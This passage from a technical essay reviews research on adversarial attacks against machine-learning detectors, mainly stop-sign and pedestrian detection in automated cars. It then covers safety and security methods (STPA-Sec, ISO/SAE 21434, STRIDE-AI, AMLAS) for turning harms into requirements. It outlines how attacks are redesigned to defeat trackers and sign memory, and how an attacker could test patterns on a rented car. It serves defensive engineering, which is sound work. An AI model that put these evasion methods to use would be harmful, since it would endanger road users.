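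At the clinic, an unnecessary follow-up might cost €200, so 3.8 a day would cost €190,000 over 250 working days. If attackers tamper with one scan a year and the defence stops them, it is worth the money only if that attack would have done more than €190,000 of harm, as it might if a patient's cancer went untreated. If nobody attacks the clinic, the defence only sends healthy people for more tests. Even with few false alarms, the clinic can't decide whether to use the defence without estimating how often attacks occur.

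Money is also a poor measure of some of these harms, and the person harmed may not be the one who chooses the threshold. When a bank declines a genuine payment, it loses a small fee, but the customer may be stranded at a petrol station.

### Time to react and time to change

A bank has to approve or decline a card payment while the customer waits at the till. It can take a day to decide on a new account, and a mail provider can hold a suspicious attachment for a few minutes. The extra time allows slower checks or human review, and can also deprive the attacker of information.

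*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam defence as a system with several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change made the difference.

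A system can also stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Evtimov and colleagues recommend this because attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. How well it works depends on the application. A phone can lock after five failed face scans, though this will annoy an owner it fails to recognize in bad light. The limit is less useful against a thief with 1,000 stolen cards, who can make a first attempt with each card unless the bank can connect the attempts.

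The last of the defender's conditions is how quickly he can change the system. Malware detectors have to change often whether or not anyone studies them. In the data that Li and colleagues used, between 27% and 50% of the malware families each month had not appeared in the previous month's sample. They simulated a detector retrained monthly on 500 newly labelled files. The basic update took about 15 minutes of computing. The strongest defence against altered programs took more than 18 hours, which a monthly schedule allows, but it cut detection of ordinary malware by 32–44%. A version that took 46 minutes kept nearly all of that detection and was almost as robust.

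Frequent updates can also make an attacker's copy of the model out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models keep changing. But a retrained model can share the old one's weaknesses. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika, changing only the random start, attacks that were prepared on one copy and changed ten bytes fooled the other copy 35% of the time. Attackers who trained several copies of their own did much better.

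Google runs the model on its own servers, so it was able to replace it with one that uses a defence Nasr and colleagues developed. An attacker with large resources must now change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time at component level. A manufacturer whose model runs in equipment it has already sold can't count on fixing it as quickly, so it needs a larger safety margin at release.

### How often do real attackers do this?

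Criminals send malware, phishing pages and spam, but it is much less clear how often they use the gradient-based methods common in the research literature. In these methods, an attacker calculates gradients, which show how to change an input so that the model's error grows fastest.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident that involved such calculations. They then examined a commercial phishing detector that had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The cropped and blurred pages described earlier came from the same detector and used tricks that were decades old.

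Practitioners seem to share this view. The project began at a 2022 seminar where Grosse presented a survey of people who work with machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded from the survey that most attacks in the literature did not worry practitioners, and several participants from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This is useful evidence of what practitioners plan for but weaker evidence of what attackers do, because practitioners know only about the attacks they have noticed.

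Lists of real-world cases can also overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) re-examines published cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

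The most likely explanation is that attackers use whichever method works with the least money and effort, and guessing often works. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the faster team's approach, but researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

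In newer work, Nasr and colleagues still know of very few cases in which real adversaries used gradients to do harm. But they argue that Magika was an exception to the usual balance of effort, because misleading a small public model was easier than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. There may be more exceptions as tools like theirs and those of Scano and colleagues become easier to use.

One objection to this is that the attacks that matter most are the least likely to be recorded, because a successful evasion is one that the detector missed. The phishing study has this weakness. It covered pages about which the detector was unsure, so a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been in the sample. On their closing slide, Apruzzese and colleagues asked, "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

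Victims' reports of stolen money and investigators' recovery of the malware that got in partly fill the gap. Investigators may not be able to tell how the malware's author made it, because a few bytes chosen by an optimiser can look like any other filler. The argument about effort is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on detection, but it applies only where guessing still takes less effort.

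A firm can also look for missed attacks by checking a random sample of the inputs it accepted. Suppose the mail provider's analysts examine 3,000 accepted files and find nothing malicious. They can then say with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of accepted files are malicious, assuming they would recognise one. At 10 million files a day, almost 10,000 attacks could still go undetected every day.

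Because the evidence is this thin, the mail provider should first require its scanner to withstand the simple tricks that criminals are known to use. Where an attacker can easily get the model, as with Magika, it should also require the scanner to withstand optimised attacks, without waiting for a recorded incident.

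## When does a successful attack on a model make the whole system fail?

The earlier example of a car that usually brakes even though a sticker fools its classifier used invented figures. For automated driving, researchers have measured real ones by testing the same attacks on individual components and on the whole system.

For years, few security researchers working on automated driving tested the whole system. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers in the field, which contained 63 attacks and defences. Researchers had tested 74.6% of these only at the component level. For camera object detection, the most popular target, only 7.4% had a system-level test. But nearly all attack papers on drones and speech recognition tested the whole system. Cost is one likely reason system-level tests were rare in driving research, since a suitable test vehicle can cost $250,000. The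 survey covers work only up to 2021.

Shen and colleagues then ran their own test in a simulator, driving a car towards a stop sign at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in varied weather and light. Two published attacks never made the car cross the stop line. A third, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of the frames within 10 m, but made the car fail only at 10 mph.

### Why the car still stopped

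In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors. They tested five combinations of a published attack and a detector. The attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, all put a printed pattern on the sign.

The researchers printed full-size stop signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m. The component-level attack success rate, here the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly discarded detections at the rate measured for each distance. The simulated car used planning and control methods from existing driving software. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting, none of the five attacks made the car run a sign at which it would otherwise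 have stopped.

The object tracker saved the car. A detector examines each frame separately, and the tracker links the results so that the system doesn't lose a sign when something briefly blocks the view. With the settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, a tracker starts to follow an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to ensure that the tracker isn't following the sign when the car reaches the last point where it can brake in time.

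At 30 mph, that point was about 15 m from the sign. Under the SIB attack, one detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in any given six consecutive frames is 0.096⁶, which is less than one in a million.

The highest component-level rate, 71.2%, is misleading because it averages over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector couldn't recognise the sign even without the pattern. In the four nearest ranges, the attack raised the average share of missed frames only from about 24% to 35%.

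A car's brakes affect whether an attack on its vision system succeeds. The original FTE attack hid the stop sign from one detector in 96% of frames at 30–35 m but only 12% at 20–25 m. When Wang and colleagues simulated gentle braking from 35 mph, this attack made the car run the sign in 20% of simulations with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking the attack never succeeded, because the car could get much closer before it had to brake, and at that distance it detected the sign much more reliably. So the finding that published attacks caused no violations holds for a particular car, and a heavier vehicle with weaker brakes might have run the sign.

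The simulation may also have made the attacks look weaker than they are. It discarded detections one frame at a time, but a real pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the two images are almost identical. Misses would then come in longer runs, so the tracker would drop the sign more often.

### Attacks planned around the whole car

Wang and colleagues next redesigned the attacks to take the rest of the car into account. An attacker computes a pattern by placing it on images of a sign at many sizes and adjusting it until the detector misses the sign in as many images as possible. Earlier attacks used all sizes equally often, but the sign appears small for most of a car's approach. Its width doubles as the car drives from 40 m to 20 m away, and doubles again over the next 10 m. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s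 pixels wide is therefore proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attacks use sizes in that proportion.

They also cover a narrower range of distances. Once the car is too close to stop, it no longer matters whether the detector sees the sign, and there is no need to hide a sign that is too far away for the detector to see. A narrower range makes the pattern easier to compute. In one test, a pattern made for small signs succeeded in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for one that had to work at all sizes.

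The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car ran the sign. It omits three settings because Wang and colleagues compared only settings in which the car always stopped when nobody attacked it.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
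| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from 0% to 71.7%, which Wang and colleagues call an increase of "around 70%". They must mean percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Using only the realistic sizes raised the average to 20%, and using only the narrower range raised it to 28%, so most of the effect came from combining them.

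The component-level success rates hardly predict these results. The original RP2 attack had a success rate of 71.2% and caused no violations at 25 mph. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v3 had a success rate of 70.4% and caused violations in 40% of runs at the same speed. More of the redesigned attack's successes came at the distances where the car still had to decide whether to brake.

The redesigned FTE attacks also worked better at higher speeds, because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the patterns are more effective. ShapeShifter worked only at the lowest speed, when the camera captured more frames close to the sign. Driving slowly may therefore protect a car from one pattern but expose it to another.

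The car handled attacks on stop signs better than attacks that hide pedestrians. Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt printed with a pattern that hides people from detectors. The published version of this attack, which was not designed with the whole car in mind, caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. A version redesigned for the whole car caused them in 82%.

### Tests on commercial cars

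All these results come from a simulator, and the attacker knew the detector's parameters. Some of the same researchers later tested the attacks on commercially available cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from the best-selling brands in the United States. They drove each car at 5 mph past altered signs on the roof of a parking garage, and counted an attack as successful if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it.

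The carmakers don't publish their models, so the researchers computed the patterns on two public detectors and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They used three attacks and only the signs that each car could recognise, which gave 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The attacks succeeded in 6.67% of the tests, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for patterns transferred from one model to another.

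The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because the papers generally counted frames and the road tests counted whole approaches to a sign. The low average also hides a serious weakness in one car. The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving that car and stop signs, and failed every time in the other 28.

An attacker can do better than the average against that car by printing all six patterns for the stop sign, testing them on a borrowed or rented car of the same model, and keeping one that works. The original papers would have been a poor guide to choosing a pattern. RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, but one of its patterns fooled the car every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but it failed in every test here.

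The tests measured what the car displayed and not whether it braked, so they did not cover the whole vehicle. In a car where the driver does the braking, a missing dashboard symbol may have no consequence.

### How memory helps against one attack and hurts against another

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep a recognised sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, whereas a tracker normally keeps an object for no more than about three seconds.

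This memory makes it harder to hide a sign. The car needs to recognise the sign only once, so the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it. But an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed at only one such moment.

Suppose a car can recognise an ordinary sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign. It then has d/(vt) opportunities to store it. Researchers usually divide the distance into n segments and measure an attack success rate for each, f₁ to fₙ. Each segment contains k = d/(nvt) opportunities. Wang and colleagues estimate the chances of a successful attack as follows:

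- Hiding a real sign: f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ
- Creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

For example, a car that sees signs from 30 m, drives at 25 mph and needs 0.3 seconds to store a sign has about nine opportunities to do so. An attacker who can hide the sign with a probability of 90% each time must succeed all nine times, so the overall probability of success is 0.9⁹, or 39%. If the attacker can instead create a false sign with a probability of only 10% each time, one success is enough, so the overall probability is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The false-sign attack is therefore more dangerous for this car, even though its success rate at component level is nine times lower.

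Averaging an attack's success rate over distance can mislead even more. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half has an average success rate of 50%. If the car remembers the signs it has detected, this attack can never hide a real sign but can always create a false one.

Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to published attacks, using their own outdoor measurements and assuming that the attacker knew the detector. Taking memory into account reduced the estimated success of hiding a sign from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. The version of SIB that creates false signs succeeded only about a third as often as the hiding version at component level, but its estimated success with memory was 87.6%, almost twice that of hiding. Nobody tested false signs on the four cars, so road tests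 have not confirmed this estimate.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the opportunities are independent, which they probably aren't. The same pattern in the same light is likely to keep working or keep failing. If all nine opportunities in the example succeeded or failed together, hiding the sign would work 90% of the time and creating a false one 10%, matching the component-level rates. The actual rates for a given car probably lie between these figures and the formulas' results of 39% for hiding a sign and 61% for creating one.

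Memory may not explain the low success rate on the road either. The attacks fooled only one of the four cars, which has memory, and they all failed on the one car without it. Four cars are too few to prove that memory is useless, but the attacks may have failed because the patterns didn't transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own models. Wang and colleagues call memory only a "potential major factor".

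The low speed of the tests also matters, because a car at 5 mph has five times as many opportunities to store a sign as a car at 25 mph. In the example above, the attacker's chance of hiding the sign would fall from 39% at 25 mph to less than 1% at 5 mph. If memory did protect the cars in the garage, it would protect them less at the higher speeds of an ordinary road.

### When other parts overrule the model

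Trackers and memories work with the detector's output. Some driving systems also have parts that can reject the model's output when it conflicts with other information. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three such systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, which research teams had entered in a public competition on the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker knew the vision model's parameters but nothing about the other parts, and could place one printed pattern in the scene.

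Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three systems, but those designed to steer it off course did not work against TCP or NEAT, even though they changed the models' outputs. On a straight road, for example, the pattern made TCP's model aim left, but the car stayed in its lane.

Both systems compare the direction chosen by the model with the next point on a GPS route. If the two differ too much, the car steers towards the GPS point. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the same pattern drove the car out of its lane. NEAT resisted the pattern even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering commands. But the controller could not cope with a larger error. With the rule still off, NEAT's car left its lane when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant wrong angle.

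Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. This assumes that the attacker can't falsify the GPS signal. The rule also doesn't protect against the patterns that stop the car, because a stationary car is still pointing the right way.

The experiment tested only competition entries, and the researchers know of no vehicle on the road that uses them. They also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns to make the patterns easier to compute, so the attacks that worked might have failed in real sunlight.

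### Do the surrounding parts protect the car?

Component tests often exaggerate the danger of attacks that hide something, as with the stop sign, because the attacker has to keep succeeding until it is too late for the car to respond. But the patterned T-shirt caused many collisions without any special planning, and component tests can greatly understate the danger of a false sign. A car maker that discounts every component-level result by the same factor would therefore underestimate some attacks.

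A more worrying interpretation is that the parts around the model protect a car only until attackers plan for them. The redesigned stop-sign attacks support this, and they didn't require attackers to know exactly how the tracker worked. At 35 mph, across six combinations of tracker and brake settings, the redesigned FTE attack caused violations in about 98% of runs, compared with 18% for the original.

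*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers 21 papers in which an attack affected how a vehicle drove or flew. In one, patches that looked like dirt on the road made cars steer out of their lane. In another, neither the camera nor the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected a specially shaped traffic cone, and the car drove into it.

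SlowTrack, the most recent of the 21, makes the detector report many objects that aren't there. The detector and tracker then take longer to process each frame, and the car reacts too late. The car crashed in 95% of the tests. The attack works partly because of the tracker that kept the simulated car from running the stop sign. These papers can't show how often attacks succeed in general, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues chose only papers whose attacks affected the vehicle.

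The road tests don't show whether attacks designed for the whole car would work on commercial cars. Wang and colleagues tested only patterns that earlier researchers had shown to transfer between models, which excluded the redesigned attack from 2023. The 6.67% success rate is therefore for attacks that were designed against a detector but tested on a whole car. An attack designed for the whole car might do much better, or it might fail because the attacker can't get the car's own model to practise on.

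The GPS rule is the best evidence that some protection can hold up against an attacker who plans around it. A tracker and a memory depend on the same detector as the rest of the car, so an attacker who fools the detector at the right moments defeats them too. The GPS signal doesn't pass through the camera, so no printed pattern can change it. A second sensor isn't enough by itself, because a single object can be made to fool both sensors, as the traffic cone showed. A car maker that relies on another part of the system for security should therefore check whether the attacker in its threat model can also influence the information that part uses.

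## How is a requirement for the model derived from a harm to the system?

A carmaker can't set a requirement for its sign detector by copying an attack success rate from a research paper, because in the stop-sign experiments those rates hardly predicted whether the car would stop. It has to start from the harm and work down to the detector, in five steps:

1. Name the loss that nobody will accept. For the car, the loss is a death or injury at a junction. A wrong label is not a loss in itself.
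2. Find the states of the whole system that can lead to this loss. The car may enter the junction when it should have stopped, or brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.
3. Find out how an attacker could bring about each state. He could put a sticker on the stop sign, poison the training photographs, corrupt the car's map or break into the brake software.
4. Divide the duty of preventing this among the components, including any people who can help.
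5. Write each component's share as a requirement that somebody can check.

In the fourth step, the carmaker has some choice in how much to require of the camera. If the car also has a map of stop signs, the requirement for the camera can be less strict, provided that the attacker with the sticker can't change the map as well. Without a map, the car has to rely almost entirely on the camera to detect stop signs.

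The fifth step is often the weakest. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) reviewed published safety arguments for automated driving and found that they rarely connect the system's requirements to the component's. One template has a sample claim that the vehicle will have at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim that the detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show how the 87% affects the number of crashes.

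### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety method that treats a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it. Young and Leveson adapted the method to security as STPA-Sec.

The analyst lists the unacceptable losses, draws the control loops and then looks for contexts in which each control action would be dangerous. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. A car, for example, could fail to brake at a stop sign, brake on a clear motorway, brake too late, or release the brakes before it has stopped. The analyst must state the context because *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) defines a control action as unsafe only in the contexts where it causes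 a hazard.

*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) applies STPA-Sec to a ship's ballast control. The analyst turns the unsafe actions into security constraints before looking for scenarios that could violate them. This order is useful against attackers because the constraints don't depend on the method of attack. For example, the constraint that a car must start braking while it can still stop at the line applies whether the attacker uses a sticker, a projector or a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

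*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) points out that STPA also covers accidents in which no component fails. A tracker that drops a stop sign after six consecutive misses is working as its designers intended, but the car may still run the sign.

However, none of the steps estimates how likely an attack is or how often the car may violate a constraint, so STPA-Sec doesn't produce a detection rate. The original method also didn't cover security problems that don't affect safety, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). For example, a competitor who buys a car and copies its detector causes no unsafe control action. A later variant, STPA-SafeSec, was meant to cover such problems.

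### Impact and feasibility

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (August 2021), sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The analyst describes the harm (the damage scenario), what an attacker does to cause it (the threat scenario) and the sequence of actions this requires (the attack path). In the example, the damage scenario is a collision at the junction, and the threat scenario is that an attacker makes the detector miss the sign. One attack path is to buy the same kind of car, extract the detector's parameters, compute a pattern, print it and mount it on the sign at night.

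The analyst rates the impact of the harm and also rates the feasibility of each attack path, on four levels from very low to high. One common way to rate feasibility is to add up scores for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) notes that if several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the highest feasibility. The impact and feasibility ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the carmaker then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

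The risk value depends heavily on which attack paths the analyst thinks of. Computing a new pattern takes an expert and a lot of preparation, so the feasibility of this path might be low. If the impact is serious, the scheme in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) then gives a risk value of 3. But an attacker could also rent the car and try a few published patterns until one works, as the road tests on commercial cars suggest. If the analyst rates the feasibility of this path as high, the same threat gets a risk value of 5.

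The standard doesn't prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but it gives three examples. One considers only whether the attacker comes in through a network, from nearby, locally or physically. An attacker who puts a sticker on a street sign doesn't use the car's network or touch its hardware, so none of these categories fits the attack well.

A TARA can help a carmaker decide which threats to spend money on, but there is no way to convert a risk value of 5 into a detection rate. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that the standard covers only high-level steps and gives no use cases. There is also little experience of applying TARAs to driving perception. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites one team that included attacks on traffic signs in a TARA and another that rated the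 exposure and severity of such attacks but didn't complete the assessment.

If the carmaker retains a risk because it believes that nobody outside the company has the detector's parameters, the standard requires it to record this reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim". This is useful because the carmaker can then monitor whether the claim remains true.

### Threats to the model's assets

STRIDE is a list of six threats that Microsoft uses to analyse software: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, adapted it to machine learning and called the result STRIDE-AI. (*STRIDE-AI* (2026) is a different framework, for generative AI.)

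The method starts from assets such as datasets, labels, models and tools. For each one, the analyst asks what it is for, how it could fail, and what the failure would do to the system and its users. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis. The analyst then works out which security property each failure would violate and which of the six threats corresponds to it.

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. Devices at the plants sign their sensor readings, which makes it hard for an attacker to add false ones. But the company adds the training labels later, so the signatures can't show whether somebody has switched them. They also found that someone with access to the remote platform could double the delay in predictions by moving the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, which would make the predictions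 out of date.

STRIDE-AI would draw the carmaker's attention to its sign photographs, their labels and any pre-trained model it bought. STPA-Sec could lead to the same assets, but only if the analyst traced the missed braking command back to the training data. STRIDE-AI is weaker when the attacker touches only things the firm doesn't own, such as a street sign. It prompts the analyst to consider how a failure would affect the whole system but provides no way to calculate that effect.

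Mauri and Damiani rank the threats with a scoring scheme called DREAD, though they warn that it is subjective and can give inconsistent results. They also admit that finding threats is of little use without guidance on choosing controls, and in 2022 they knew of no control framework designed for machine learning. NIST's planned overlays are meant to provide one.

A carmaker could combine the three methods, using STPA-Sec to find the constraints on the car, a TARA to decide which attackers to plan for, and STRIDE-AI to protect the training data and the model. It would still have to calculate how well the detector must perform.

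### How many frames must the detector get right?

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and can brake at 6 m/s². (These figures are illustrative.) Ignoring reaction time, it needs 13.4² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 15 m, to stop. If the sign is recognisable on camera from 45 m away, the car travels 30 m before it must brake. This takes 2.2 seconds, so at ten frames a second the detector has 22 frames in which to detect the sign.

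Assume that the car brakes once it has detected the sign in any three frames. The carmaker will allow it to miss the sign on at most 1 in 1,000 approaches under attack. If the detector finds the sign with probability p in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of fewer than three detections is

(1 − p)²² + 22p(1 − p)²¹ + 231p²(1 − p)²⁰

The terms are the chances of zero, one and two detections. Their sum is about 0.0012 when p is 0.41 and about 0.0009 when p is 0.42, so the detector has to find the sign in about 42% of frames under attack.

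This is a lenient requirement, since an attack could hide the sign in more than half of the frames and still fail. But the requirement depends on the rest of the car. If the car takes half a second to react, it travels 6.7 m in that time and has only 17 frames left, so the detector has to find the sign in 51% of them. If the car reacts at once but needs three detections in a row, the detector has to find the sign in about 79% of the frames. So the engineers who design the tracker can make the detector's requirement much stricter without changing the detector.

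These figures assume that the frames are independent. Suppose instead that a sticker defeats the detector throughout 5% of approaches, perhaps when the sun is low, and has no effect on the others. On average, the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames, more than twice the required 42%, but the car misses the sign on 5% of approaches, which is 50 times the limit. A detector that found the sign in only half the frames, at random, would miss it on about 6 approaches in 100,000.

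So the requirement must concern the approach and not the frame. For the car's perception system, meaning the detector and tracker together, it might say:

*In dry weather and at up to 30 mph, the system must register a stop sign at least 15 m before the line on 999 of 1,000 approaches. This must hold for each lighting condition and each attack tested, where the attacker knows the detector's parameters and can attach any printed material that fits on the sign.*

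The requirement covers each lighting condition separately because the attacker can choose the time and place. If he finds that his sticker works in low sun, he can put it on a road where drivers head into the sunset, and nearly every car at that hour will miss the sign. An average over the whole day would hide this failure.

Salay and colleagues use sequences of frames in their own template for linking the two levels. They define dangerous patterns of errors, such as the detector missing a vehicle within 20 m in at least 30% of the frames of a drive. They then split the risk of a crash into how often a dangerous situation arises, how often the pattern of errors occurs in it, and how often the two together end in a crash. They also separate the conditions that affect perception and account for how often each occurs.

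A carmaker that uses the template for security shouldn't rely on low sun or busy junctions being rare, because an attacker can seek them out.

### How to record the argument

The argument now leads from a death at a junction to a count of approaches, and it relies on assumptions about brakes, trackers and attackers. An assurance case sets out such an argument and its evidence so that others can check them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a procedure and reusable argument patterns for components that use machine learning. The procedure's six stages cover the scope of the argument, the requirements, the data, training, model verification and deployment.

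One of their examples shows how a requirement becomes more specific. A car's detector must identify the pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 m away. For the model, this becomes a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian each bounding box can be, and then two requirements, to locate the pedestrian within 5 pixels and to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. No calculation connects the 0.93 to the danger at the crossing, which is the same gap that Salay and colleagues found elsewhere.

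AMLAS requires developers to validate the requirements, for example by simulating a system that meets them. This could have exposed the error in the braking example. If a simulated detector found the sign in 95% of frames but missed it throughout some approaches, it would meet the 42% requirement, and the vehicle would still drive through the junction.

The procedure takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Doing so required 34 separate items, including requirements, datasets, test results and arguments. The tests covered the simulated car as well as the model, because testing the model alone can't detect many safety violations.

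AMLAS was made for safety, so it includes a security requirement only if that requirement affects how dangerous the model's output can be. Theft of the model would usually fall outside it. Hawkins and colleagues mention adversarial behaviour as one possible source of bad inputs, but some of their remedies are better suited to accidents than to attacks. In one example, a pedestrian detector can't reach the required accuracy in every frame, so the system uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. This corrects random errors, but not those caused by a sticker that fools the detector in most of those frames.

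A carmaker could still use AMLAS for security if it stated the threat model beside each claim and included the results of adaptive attacks in the evidence. It would also have to reopen the case when somebody publishes a new attack, even if the car and the roads hadn't changed.

### Can anyone specify what a model should learn?

A more basic objection is that nobody can write a full specification for learned behaviour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written mostly by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges in certifying systems that use machine learning.

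Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, use pedestrians as an example of something developers can't write complete rules to recognize. Most pedestrians have two legs and stand upright, but some sit in wheelchairs or are half hidden behind another object. Developers train a model on examples instead, but the examples cover only some of the possible cases, so they can't replace a specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, assumes a complete specification, and Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of its recommended methods for verification and testing can't be used without one.

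They reply that developers should specify as much as possible. For example, an object more than 8 feet tall is almost certainly not a pedestrian, and moving a pedestrian sideways in the image shouldn't change the model's answer. The car can check some of these conditions while driving. Developers should also write requirements for the data. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that images should come from a camera positioned as it will be on the car, and should cover sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, would also specify the operating conditions, the limits on the model's outputs and its expected response to adversarial attacks.

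These partial specifications are useful, but each leaves openings for an attacker. The carmaker can require training images of known stickers and a record of who labelled each photograph, but it can't collect examples of an attack that nobody has tried. It can forbid automated driving in fog, but the attacker can wait for clear weather. Output limits can catch a stop sign that appears to be 30 m tall, but not a missed sign, because "no sign" is the correct output for most of the road.

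A better reply is to specify the car's behaviour. The requirement that it stop at the line doesn't depend on a definition of how a stop sign looks in pixels, because the tester knows where the signs are. Salay and Czarnecki also recommend conventional programming wherever a complete specification is possible. With suitable sensors, engineers can program a car to detect any obstacle within 10 m, so it can avoid pedestrians without recognising them as pedestrians.

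The attacks still can't all be listed, because "any printed material that fits on the sign" includes far more patterns than anyone could test. In principle, a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but current proofs usually concern small changes to individual images. Hawkins and colleagues describe a proof that a model's answer stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, and warn that it reveals little about how the model will perform in rain. It reveals just as little about a sticker, which can change part of the image by far more than 0.06.

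## Which mitigation protects which component, and at what cost?

Once the carmaker knows what its sign detector must withstand, it has to choose mitigations. Each one acts on one part of the system, and most reduce accuracy, take time or cost money.

### Training data and pre-trained models

A provenance record lists where the training photographs came from, who labelled them, and which data and settings produced each version of a model. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every model for a pedestrian detector carry a digitally signed record of its training, and that a data scientist and a security engineer both approve each new version. These rules mainly take staff time and delay releases. Signing the record can't reveal data that was poisoned beforehand, but the record is useful once an attack is discovered. If a carmaker learns that a labelling contractor took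 bribes, it can find every model trained on that contractor's labels.

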